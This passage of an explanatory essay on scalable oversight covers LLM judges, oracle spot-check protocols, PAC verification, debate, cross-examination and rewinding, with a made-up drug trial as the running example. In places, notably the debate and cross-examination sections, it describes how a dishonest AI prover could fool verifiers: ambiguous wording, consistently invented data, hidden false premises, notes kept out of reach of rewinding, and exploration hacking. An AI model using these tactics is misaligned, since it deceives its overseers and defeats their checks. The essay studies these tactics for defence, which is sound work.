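A reference helps only if the judge goes by it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. Using four sets of factual questions, they gave 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a reference and an answer and asked whether the two matched. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with a person who never played football. Half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

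When judging answers to science questions, GPT-4o scored 98.5% with the original references and 49.8% with random false ones. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that plainly matched the reference because they believed both were false. When Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that the judge believed, the drop almost disappeared. The drop was larger when the swapped name was famous, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change fast. This suggests that a judge's beliefs interfere more when they are stronger.

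Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem, and larger models were no more reliable than smaller ones in the same family. But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in any test. On the science questions, the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the version that doesn't reason fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Changing the instructions helped less. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

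The judges' behavior may have been reasonable. The swapped references were false, so a judge that rejected a matching answer disobeyed its instructions but was right about the world. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a wrong reference and grade correctly as a result. Overruling leads to wrong grades when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, although the small drops on fast-changing facts suggest that judges defer more readily there. Someone who supplies references has to decide whether to risk having the judge repeat every error in them or let it overrule them and sometimes introduce errors from gaps in its own knowledge.

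### A different model instead of a stronger one

Most of this evidence supports the third step of the regress, on which a good verifier must know about as much as the prover. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, offer some against it. They never ask the verifier for a verdict. One model answers a question, and a second model reads the answer while the researchers measure how surprising it finds each token, the small unit of text that language models process. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the surprise is

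$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the verifier gave to each token. For an answer of one token, a probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives 100. When Llama-3-8B said that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, Qwen2.5-7B found the year unlikely, and the correct year is 1941.

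Gorbett and Jana tested whether a verifier model's surprise at an answer signals that the answer is wrong, using pairs drawn from seven small open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They scored the signal by the chance that the verifier's surprise is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They then checked whether the score rises with the gap between the verifier's accuracy and the answering model's. For comparison, they had the verifier answer each question itself and checked whether the two answers agreed, which takes more compute.

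| Test | Surprise signal | Verifier answers for itself | Correlation between signal and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.749 | 0.756 | +0.12 (p = 0.71) |
| TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 0.679 | 0.782 | +0.63 (p = 0.03) |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.623 | 0.898 | −0.22 (p = 0.43) |

On MMLU, the gap in strength between the verifier and the model it checked made no detectable difference. OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, a model of the same size from another family, gave the highest score, 0.896. A far weaker model checked by Qwen-7B gave 0.828. On TriviaQA, a stronger verifier clearly helped. Pairs with large gaps averaged 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with small gaps.

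Gorbett and Jana attribute the difference to what the verifier has to know. Models from different families make different confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions, so the second model often doesn't share the first one's error. Open questions require a fact that the first model lacks, and a second model of similar size may well lack it too. The format probably also matters. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so the verifier only has to recognise it. On an open question, a correct answer can look unlikely to the verifier because its wording is unusual. The TriviaQA correlation comes from a version of the test that supplies a passage with each question, but the results for individual pairs show a similar correlation, about +0.61, without the passage.

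The "same-sized" label is loose, since the models in some pairs differ by up to 16 points in MMLU accuracy. Less knowledgeable verifiers also look worse when the results are sorted by the verifier's own accuracy instead of by the gap between the two models. In the eleven MMLU pairs whose verifier answered 62% or 72% of the questions correctly, the average score is 0.78. In the four pairs whose verifier answered 42% to 56% correctly, it is 0.57, which is close to worthless. A verifier on multiple-choice questions apparently needs to know a good deal, though not much more than the model it checks.

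Knowing the answer is also different from being able to tell whether a given answer is right. When Gorbett and Jana simply asked the verifiers whether an answer was correct, the score on MMLU was 0.518. On school maths, the best check by far was having the verifier solve the problem again, which saves no work.

No verifier in the study was weaker than the model it checked. The experiment therefore supports checking between peers, but it does not show whether checking works when the prover knows more than the verifier, which is the case that matters most for supervision.

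### Which claims need a knowledgeable judge

A judge can check answers on a subject it knows little about when it has a trustworthy reference and the question has one right answer. It still needs the skill to compare the answer with the reference, and it must defer to the reference when its own beliefs differ. This method suits exams and benchmarks better than a new question from a doctor, for which no reference answer exists yet.

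A judge that is different from the model but no more knowledgeable is useful when the facts are widely published and the claim picks one of a few possibilities. If a model names the wrong class of medicine for a well-known drug, a model of similar ability from another developer has a fair chance of avoiding the same mistake, even though it was probably trained on much the same textbooks. How much the second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, and these shared mistakes are the main difficulty with ensembles.

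To check rarely recorded facts or totals over many records, a judge must have the relevant knowledge or be able to get it. Nearly all the facts that would settle the Drug D claim are of this kind. A second model from another family is unlikely to have seen the patient files either. The probability it assigns to the numbers would mostly reflect how typical they are for a stroke drug, and a prover that invented the trial could choose numbers that look ordinary.

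## Replacing knowledge with a few trusted queries

A verifier that lacks the facts about Drug D might still be able to ask someone who has them. A hospital clerk can pull a patient's file, and a stroke specialist can say whether a scan shows a stroke. Such answers take time and money, so the verifier can get only a few of them. Theoretical computer science has fairly precise results on when a few are enough.

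The theory treats the trusted source as an oracle $O$, which the verifier can question but not inspect. It takes a question and returns an answer, say 1 for yes and 0 for no. The claim under review has the form "this procedure, run on this input with the oracle's answers, gives this result". *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a long legal contract written by an AI model. The procedure is to ask a lawyer, who serves as the oracle, about every passage. The verifier wants the same assurance after asking about only a handful.

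### Why the classical method breaks down

A proof method relativises if it still works when the computation being checked queries an oracle. Shamir's 1992 method, which lets a single prover convince a verifier of anything a computer can work out in polynomial memory, does not relativise.

The method starts by turning logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These formulas give the usual answers for zeros and ones, but they also work for other numbers. With $x=5$ and $y=3$, the first gives 15 and the second gives −7.

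The extra points make cheating hard. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree on at most $d$ points. If the prover gives a false polynomial of degree 10 and the verifier compares it with the true one at a random choice from a million points, the verifier misses the error with probability at most 1 in 100,000. The verifier must pick the point after receiving the polynomial, because a prover who knew the point in advance could choose a false polynomial that matches the true one there.

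Now suppose part of the formula is a doctor's judgment. The doctor can say whether a patient who smokes (1) and has normal blood pressure (0) is at high risk. But the verifier's random point may describe a patient with a smoking value of 5 and a blood pressure value of 3, and the doctor has no answer because no such patient exists. The prover could offer a polynomial that matches the doctor's answers to every real question, but its value at a random point generally depends on all of those answers. If a patient's record has 20 yes-or-no entries, there are about a million possible records, and the verifier would have to ask the doctor about every one to check that value.

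This limit applies to single-prover proofs in general, and a better encoding won't remove it. In 1994 complexity theorists proved that once computations can query a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated, a single prover can no longer convince the verifier of everything computable in polynomial memory. Adding a second prover that argues the opposite side makes this possible again, which is part of the theoretical case for debate.

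In 2025, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute drew from this the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Their reasoning is that the verifier in AI safety is usually a person, and human judgment is an oracle, since nobody can write it out as a formula and evaluate it at new points. The rule doesn't apply where a fixed program can do the checking, as with the self-proving models that compute greatest common divisors, and somebody may yet find a useful method that breaks it. Meeting the rule is also not enough for safety, because an oracle that everyone can query represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the machine's.

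### What no protocol can do

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a limit on how few oracle queries a verifier can make when checking a single prover's claims. For any running time $t$, there is a computation that takes $t$ steps and queries a random oracle, and whose result no protocol can reliably verify with far fewer than $t$ queries by the verifier. This holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, or if the verifier only needs protection against provers with limited computing power.

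The proofs of such results compare two oracles that answer only one question differently. A verifier that asks few questions will probably miss that one, and a dishonest prover can send it the same messages in both cases. If the correct output depends on the answer, a verifier that misses the question will be wrong about one of the two oracles.

Suppose a prover claims that an even number of 10,000 judgments came out "yes". Changing any single judgment would make a true claim false. A verifier that checks 300 judgments at random will miss the changed one 97% of the time, and the prover cannot help, because any message that would convince the verifier of a true count would also convince it of a false one.

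Barbara and colleagues note that the impossibility does not apply to every kind of oracle, and that other researchers have built short proofs for oracles that sign their answers or have an algebraic structure. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the computation instead of the oracle.

### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues call a computation $\varepsilon$-robust if changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers never changes the result, whatever the input. The majority verdict of 10,000 reviewers is robust when the vote is lopsided, but whether the number of yes votes is even or odd is not, because changing a single vote changes the result. Chen and colleagues argue that computations that rely on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn means little.

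Their simplest protocol has five steps:

1. The prover runs the whole procedure and writes down every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It compresses this list into a short fingerprint and sends the fingerprint to the verifier. The compression uses a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two lists with the same fingerprint, so the prover cannot change an entry later.
3. The prover shows, with a standard cryptographic proof, that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and makes the procedure produce the claimed result. The oracle plays no part in this step. Its answers are now ordinary data, so the classical techniques work again.
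4. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they belong to the committed list, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.
5. The verifier accepts only if every answer matches.

The prover must commit to the list before it learns which entries the verifier will pick.

Suppose the claimed result is false. Since the computation is robust, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers on the list must be wrong, and each random check finds a wrong one with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. The chance that $n$ checks all miss is therefore less than

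$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

Chen and colleagues use $2/\varepsilon$ checks, which miss at most about 13.5% of the time, and repetition lowers this further.

Suppose a result can be false only if more than 1% of its 10,000 judgments are wrong. If it is false, the probability that an expert checking 300 random judgments finds no error is below $0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%$, so the expert answers 300 questions instead of 10,000. With a million judgments and the same 1% threshold, 300 checks would still be enough, because the required number depends on what fraction of the judgments can be wrong before the result fails, and hardly at all on how many judgments there are.

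| Share of judgments that must be wrong for the claim to fail | Judgments in total | Random checks needed for 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 2% (one premise) | 50 | 149 |

In the last row, the claim rests on 50 premises and fails if any one of them is false. A verifier that picks premises at random needs about 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding a single false one, because it often picks the same premise twice. Even without repeats, it would have to check 48 of the 50. Checking each premise once takes only 50 checks and is certain to find the false one. Many arguments have this form, because a long chain of reasoning usually fails if any step is wrong.

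Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against an expert's occasional slips, but it doesn't make the claim with 50 premises any easier to check, even though the claim becomes robust in the formal sense. Suppose five experts judge each premise, which makes 250 judgments. A prover hiding one false premise must now misreport three of the five judgments on it, or 1.2% of the total, and catching a misreport with 95% probability takes 249 random checks.

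The Drug D claim contains both kinds of question. If 12 more of the treated patients had had strokes, the 95% confidence interval would no longer rule out that the drug does nothing. So a prover that falsifies outcomes must falsify at least 12 of the trial's 1,200 files, or 1%, to make an ineffective drug look effective by this test. An auditor who compares 300 random files with the hospitals' own records would find at least one falsified file about 97% of the time. But the auditor can't learn from this comparison whether patients were assigned to the drug at random. That is a single premise, and if it is false, the conclusion can be wrong even if all 1,200 files are correct.

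The protocol is also hard for an honest prover to follow. In the formal model, the prover can question the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a lawyer, doing so would use up the time the protocol is meant to save, so in practice an AI model would have to predict the lawyer's answers. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch. A model that predicts each answer correctly 99.9% of the time would pass 300 checks only 74% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time would pass about 5% of the time, though the result might well be correct in both cases.

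### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The fingerprint protects the verifier only if the prover cannot break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. That version needs more work when the procedure is adaptive, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a lawyer might first classify each clause of a contract and then say whether a clause of that type is enforceable.

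A prover could cheat here by asking the wrong question, even if it reports every answer accurately. If the lawyer classified a clause as a penalty and the prover then asks whether it would be enforceable as a deposit, the lawyer's answer is true but useless. The verifier must therefore check the questions as well as the answers, and it works backwards.

The prover first sends a short checksum of the list of answers at each level. It then proves that the enforceability answers lead to the claimed result, using an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. The verifier asks the lawyer the questions behind those entries. Next, the prover proves that these questions followed from the classifications. This proof requires the verifier to read a few entries in the list of classifications, which the lawyer also confirms. The classification questions depend only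 on the text of the contract, so an ordinary interactive proof can check them and the process stops.

This type of proof guarantees only that the prover's list is close to one that works. Without the checksums, the prover could use one slightly false list of classifications in one proof and a different one in the next, moving further from the truth at each level. The checksum prevents this because at most one of the lists close to a given list has that checksum.

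With $d$ levels, the verifier asks the oracle about $d/\varepsilon$ questions instead of about $1/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. As in the verifier regress, each check calls for another. This chain ends because its lowest level depends only on the input, whereas the question of whether to trust the lawyer has no such level.

### Structured databases

If the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, the verifier no longer needs robustness, and a single question to the oracle is enough. The prover commits to a polynomial $G$, whose value $G(i)$ is the $i$-th question, and a polynomial $F$, whose value $F(i)$ is the answer to it. It proves that the procedure gives the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point $u$, has the prover reveal $G(u)$ and $F(u)$, and asks the oracle whether

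$$F(u)=O(G(u)).$$

If any recorded answer is false, $F$ and $O(G)$ are different polynomials, so they agree at very few points. For a procedure with a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a number system with $2^{128}$ elements, the chance that a false $F$ passes is at most about 3 in $10^{31}$.

Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be converted into such a polynomial, and give the web as an example. The conversion is standard, but somebody trustworthy has to evaluate the polynomial at $u$, which is almost never the address of a real entry. The value at $u$ generally depends on every entry, so whoever answers the verifier's one question has to process the whole database or prepare it in advance. The operator of a trial registry could choose to offer this service, but nobody could offer it for the web, and a doctor could not answer such a question at all.

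### Sampling the world directly

An oracle answers any question the verifier chooses, but verifiers often cannot choose what they observe in the world. A hospital can record what happens to its next 300 patients, but it cannot decide in advance what sort of patients they will be. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, developed a theory for verifiers in this position, called PAC verification after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning from examples.

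The claim concerns a trained model $h$, for instance one that predicts strokes. It states that on the verifier's population of patients, $h$ makes at most slightly more errors than the best model in some class $\mathcal H$:

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le \min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{err}(h')+\varepsilon.$$

The verifier draws its own random examples, and the untrusted prover has more data or can choose which cases to look up. With high probability, the verifier must accept a good model from an honest prover and must not accept a bad model from any prover.

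The verifier can estimate the error rate of $h$ to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 740 random patients. It is harder to check that no other model in the class does much better, because the verifier cannot try them all. The prover's extra data helps with this second check.

For a broad class of yes-or-no functions, Goldwasser and colleagues gave a protocol in which the prover can look up any case it chooses while the verifier uses only random samples. The verifier asks the prover to label the cases whose labels it needs, mixed with some whose labels it already knows. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) uses the same trick in a simple protocol. The verifier shuffles a few labelled examples into a large unlabelled batch, asks the prover to label them all, and rejects if the prover gets any of the known ones wrong. Because the prover can't tell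 which examples are tests, a verifier with 300 hidden examples will catch a prover that mislabels 1% of the batch more than 95% of the time. A verifier that accepts has a large set of labels that are almost all correct.

How much a prover saves the verifier varies a great deal with the task:

- To estimate how many different items occur in a population of up to $N$ kinds, a verifier working alone needs roughly $N$ samples. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026), an untrusted prover reduces this to roughly $\sqrt N$. For a million kinds of item, that is on the order of a thousand samples.
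- Some analyses ask a dataset $k$ questions, each depending on the previous answers. The best methods need a number of samples that grows like $\sqrt k$, but Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, showed that checking the result takes a number that grows only like $\log k$.
- Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of functions for which checking needs as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved a more general limit, under which the verifier's samples must grow at least with the square root of the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied its functions are.

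The saving in Ngo and Kim's case comes from publishing all $k$ answers. A later user can replay the analysis with the published answers, which fixes every question before the test, and then check all the answers on one fresh sample. A sample of about 2,100 is enough to estimate the answers to a thousand fixed yes-or-no questions, all to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 3,500 is enough for a million questions. Replaying takes about as long as the original analysis, so the user saves data but not computing time. The published answers can also fail the test at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the original data, even if the original analysts were honest.

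The same approach works for claims about an AI model's performance, where each data point may need an expert's grade. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) gives a protocol in which the verifier draws about $1/g^2$ samples, where $g$ is the gap between an acceptable claim and one it must reject. The prover grades all of them, and the verifier grades only about $1/g$ itself. For a gap of five percentage points, the verifier draws on the order of 400 samples and grades 20. Couteau and colleagues also proved that the number of fresh samples cannot be much smaller, however much the prover and verifier communicate.

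Their work also offers a way to keep an honest prover from failing after one mismatch. Expert graders often disagree, so the verifier's test measures the difference between scores and penalizes the prover only by the size of that difference. If the two sides' scores differ by $\kappa$ on average, the effective gap shrinks from $g$ to $g-2\kappa$. With a ten-point gap, an average disagreement of two points raises the number of grades the verifier needs from about 10 to about 28, and at five points the guarantee disappears. In *No Free Labels*, the markers reached no clear verdict on 14% of responses, which suggests that the margin may be small in practice.

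*Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) poses the open question of which statistical claims a verifier could check with a constant number of fresh samples, however large the population. It suggests mixing real tests with decoys that the prover cannot distinguish from them, so that the prover must behave as if the verifier could always catch it.

### When the checker can make mistakes

Chen and colleagues let human answers define what is correct, and an algorithm does the checking. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the theory, the person is the verifier and may get a check wrong. Zhang and colleagues require two bounds for each check, which can be written as a single formula.

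Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1-c(1-q).$$

The review starts with an evidence value of 1. Each passed check multiplies the value by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. For $\delta=5\%$, the threshold is 20.

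This rule works even if the prover adapts its answers and the person chooses each question based on the last reply. If the claim is false, the evidence value does not rise on average from one round to the next, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20.

If a false claim passes each check half the time, a person who never errs needs five passes to reach the threshold. For a person who carries out 90% of checks correctly, each pass multiplies the evidence by only 1.8, so they need six. Even if the model always answers properly, a true claim is then guaranteed only a $0.9^6\approx 53\%$ chance of surviving all six. The review therefore has to be long enough to catch false claims but short enough not to reject too many true ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, where a false claim passes a correct check 20% of the time and the person's reliability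 declines slowly from 98.5%, any length from 2 to 11 checks meets both of their targets, but in other cases no length does.

Their conference schedule is such a case. If there are 100 requirements, a faulty schedule may break only one, and the person is right 90% of the time, then acceptance at the 5% level takes 332 passed checks. The guaranteed chance that a correct schedule passes them all is below one in a quadrillion. Reading through all 100 requirements once would be far better. The problem is the same as with the 50-premise claim, but human error is added.

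Small checks do work well when each one covers the whole claim. Suppose an AI model claims that a table $C$ is the product of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$. The verifier can pick a random column $t$ of zeros and ones, compute $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$, and compare them. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, wherever the error is. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with multiplying the tables out directly.

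| Method | Highest chance of accepting a false product | Lowest chance of accepting a true one |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply directly, once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five checks meet both targets, accepting at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones. Four checks would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones. However, the figures for human reliability are assumed rather than measured. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it also meets both targets.

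Zhang and colleagues also simulated one language model questioning another without any prescribed checks, and the results show how much the guarantee depends on those checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was right. In a stronger pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and still accepted right answers twice as often as wrong ones. One explanation they offer is that the weaker questioner challenged only what it partly understood.

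### What the verifier still has to trust

All of these protocols reduce the number of facts the verifier must have without making the prover more honest. To check Drug D's 1,200 outcomes, the verifier needs access to 300 files, and to check the stroke-prediction model, it needs a sample of patients. The verifier needs no medical training to compare a file with a record.

But the source has to be right. The spot checks compare the prover's list with the oracle's answers, so they can't catch an error in the hospital's own files. Robustness helps if such errors are rare and scattered, but not if the hospital misdiagnosed a whole category of strokes. Random samples from the wrong population have the same weakness. The trust problem thus moves from the verifier to the source, which is progress only if the source is easier to vouch for. A clerk who copies out a file is probably easier to vouch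 for than a language model's judgment about neurology, but a specialist whose judgment defines the right answer may not be.

The verifier also needs to know the procedure that connects the source's answers to the claim. For the contract, the procedure is to ask the lawyer about every passage. For the schedule, it is to check a list of requirements that the organiser writes before the review begins. For Drug D, it is to ask a list of questions about the trial, and writing that list takes medical knowledge that the verifier can't get from any number of spot checks. If the prover proposes the procedure, it could leave out the question whose answer would refute the claim.

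Chen and colleagues model a verifier that has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it. They list as an open problem whether any protocol could work when the verifier has no such description, as when people train an AI system to do something they cannot do themselves. They also leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and nobody has yet tested their protocols in practice.

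## Cross-examination

Random checks work badly when a claim fails on a single hidden point, such as one false premise among 50. A second AI model that knows which premise is false could point to it, leaving the verifier one premise to check. Debate and related methods try to get this help from models that the verifier doesn't trust. They either give one model a reason to expose another's errors or stop a model from adjusting its account as it is questioned.

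### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI models by having two of them argue before a human judge. Both models see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

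In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest.

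A counting example shows how a debate can reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine prime numbers from 1 to 20, when there are eight. Bob disputes this, so Alice must give a count for each half of the range. Alice says four up to 10, which is right, and five from 11 to 20, which is wrong, so Bob picks the second half. Whenever Alice divides a false total, at least one part must also be false, and Bob picks a false part. After at most five divisions, Alice is left claiming that a particular number, say 20, is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't. For numbers up to a billion, about 30 divisions are enough. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end.

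The same method would settle a dispute about Drug D's results. If Alice says that 30 of the 600 treated patients had a stroke and Bob says 42, Alice has to break her count down by hospital, then by ward, then by month, until she and Bob disagree about a single patient. The judge then opens one file, whereas an auditor working alone needed about 300. Debate can also settle the claim that an even number of 10,000 expert judgments came out "yes", which no single prover can demonstrate with only a few checks. After 14 divisions, the debaters disagree about one judgment, and the judge asks the expert about it.

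Irving and colleagues proved a general result. Let $H$ be a quick check that the judge can carry out on a question $q$ and the debaters' statements. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x_1\,\forall y_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall y_2\cdots\; H(q,x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots)=1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_1$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($y_1$), Alice has a further statement $x_2$, and so on, until the judge's check comes out in Alice's favour. Every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial memory, fits this form. A single prover needs arithmetic that breaks down when the computation consults an oracle, but the debaters only make ordinary statements about real cases, and the judge evaluates $H$ once. $H$ can therefore include a question to a doctor or a database, so debate relativises.

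The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, have unlimited computing power, and reveal only real evidence to the judge. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the judge the coin. In a debate about Drug D, the judge would similarly need to see the patients' files.

### Questions to separate copies

A liar does much better when it doesn't have to commit to a story in advance. Irving and colleagues measured this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels that the programs took turns revealing, one at a time. Neither program could lie about a pixel's value. One always argued for the true digit, and the other tried to get the judge to pick a wrong one.

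| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar keeps its claim open | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

A commitment to a digit is easier to enforce than one made in ordinary language, because words can have several meanings. In 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people about physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating block of ice with an air bubble inside it melts. The dishonest debaters often relied on ambiguous phrases. For example, "the iceberg's displacement" can include the air or leave it out, so a debater could choose whichever meaning suited the current objection.

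The same trick would work for Drug D. Suppose that 30 treated patients had a stroke during the trial and another 30 dropped out and then had one, so the drug did nothing. Alice argues in two steps:

1. Thirty of the treated patients had a stroke.
2. It is fair to compare the treated patients with the untreated ones.

The first step is true only if "the treated patients" means those who stayed to the end, and the second is true only if it means all 600. Whichever step Bob attacks, Alice can adopt the meaning that makes it true. Bob could explain the trick, but the judge may not have the time or background to follow.

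Barnes and Christiano proposed a remedy in 2020. A debater may question copies of its opponent as it was earlier in the debate, and may show the judge their answers. The copies can't see what has happened since or what the other copies answer. Before choosing a step to attack, Bob asks copies of Alice whether "the treated patients" includes those who dropped out. If they say yes, Bob attacks the count and asks the judge to open the file of a patient who left. If they say no, Bob attacks the comparison. If some say yes and others no, Bob shows the judge the contradiction. Answering at random doesn't help Alice much, because ten copies that each say yes half the time will all agree only about once in 500 attempts.

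A copy's answer can depend only on the question and on what Alice knew when the copy was made. The copies therefore behave like a fixed table with an entry for every possible question, and Alice has in effect committed to the whole table, even if it is too long to write down. Bob can search it for conflicting entries and show the judge only those. In theory, this lets a debate settle questions whose solutions are exponentially long, such as whether an enormous timetable can satisfy a set of rules that each concern a few entries. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

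Cross-examination can expose a false story whose parts conflict, but not one that is consistent. A lying witness in court has to improvise details and remember them. A model can instead use a fixed rule that turns each patient's number into an invented age, medical history and outcome. Every copy of the model could then apply the same rule and give the same account of patient 417, and the totals would come to 30 and 60 strokes however many questions Bob asked. Bob would have to check a registry or a hospital's records to find out that there was no trial.

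It also misses errors that the debaters share. If both models learned from the same journals to trust an unreliable scan for diagnosing strokes, neither will question the diagnoses before the judge. A debater may also hold back an argument it knows, avoiding a strategy during training so that the training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody currently knows how to rule it out reliably.

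The rule can also penalize honest debaters. If a question is vague enough, two honest copies may answer it differently, and a dishonest opponent could search for such questions. Barnes and Christiano also worried that training might be unstable, because the rule rewards a model for being predictable to some copies of itself and unpredictable to others.

### Rewinding a single model

A verifier that runs the prover on its own machines can save the model's state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this to question one model without assuming that any model is honest. They build on Chen and colleagues' spot-check protocol, in which a cryptographic fingerprint commits the prover to its list of the oracle's answers. Rewinding makes the fingerprint unnecessary:

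1. The model works through the whole computation and produces an encoded record of it, including the oracle's answers, but doesn't send it. The verifier saves the model's state.
2. The verifier asks for one entry in the record and notes the reply.
3. It restores the saved state, so the model has no memory of the question, and asks for another entry.
4. It uses the replies to check that the record leads to the claimed result, and it puts a few of the recorded questions to the oracle itself.

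No reply can depend on the other questions, so the model does no better than if it had fixed the entire record in advance. The guarantee needs no cryptography and holds even if the model has unlimited computing power. Like the earlier protocol, it covers only robust computations, which can tolerate a few wrong answers from the oracle. It also fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind, such as on an outside server.

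Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that made between 256 and 67 million calls to an oracle, a digit classifier like the judge in Irving and colleagues' experiment. The verifier made a median of about 76 calls and had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. It had to read each computation's description once in advance. After that, it was faster than redoing the computation for computations of at least about seven million calls, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. The computations must have been very robust, because 76 random checks can make the error that small only if a false result requires roughly 30% of the oracle's answers to be wrong. If 1% were enough, as in the audit of Drug D's files, the same assurance would take about 2,800 checks.

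For Drug D, rewinding would stop a model from adjusting its answers about one patient to match its earlier answers about another. But a model that used a fixed rule to invent the trial would still pass every test except the comparison with the hospitals' files.

### Two provers and one experiment

Refereed learning applies the idea of two competing provers to claims about AI models. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing one protein can mean making it, purifying it and imaging it with an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to run as few experiments as possible. Two provers offer to help, and the researcher knows that one is honest but not which.

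In the simplest protocol, the researcher picks proteins at random and asks both provers for the two models' predictions and the experimental results. If the reports agree, they must be right, because one prover is honest. If they disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value, which takes at most one experiment however many values are in dispute. The prover that got that value wrong is the liar, so the researcher discards its reports, uses the other's and chooses the model with fewer errors.

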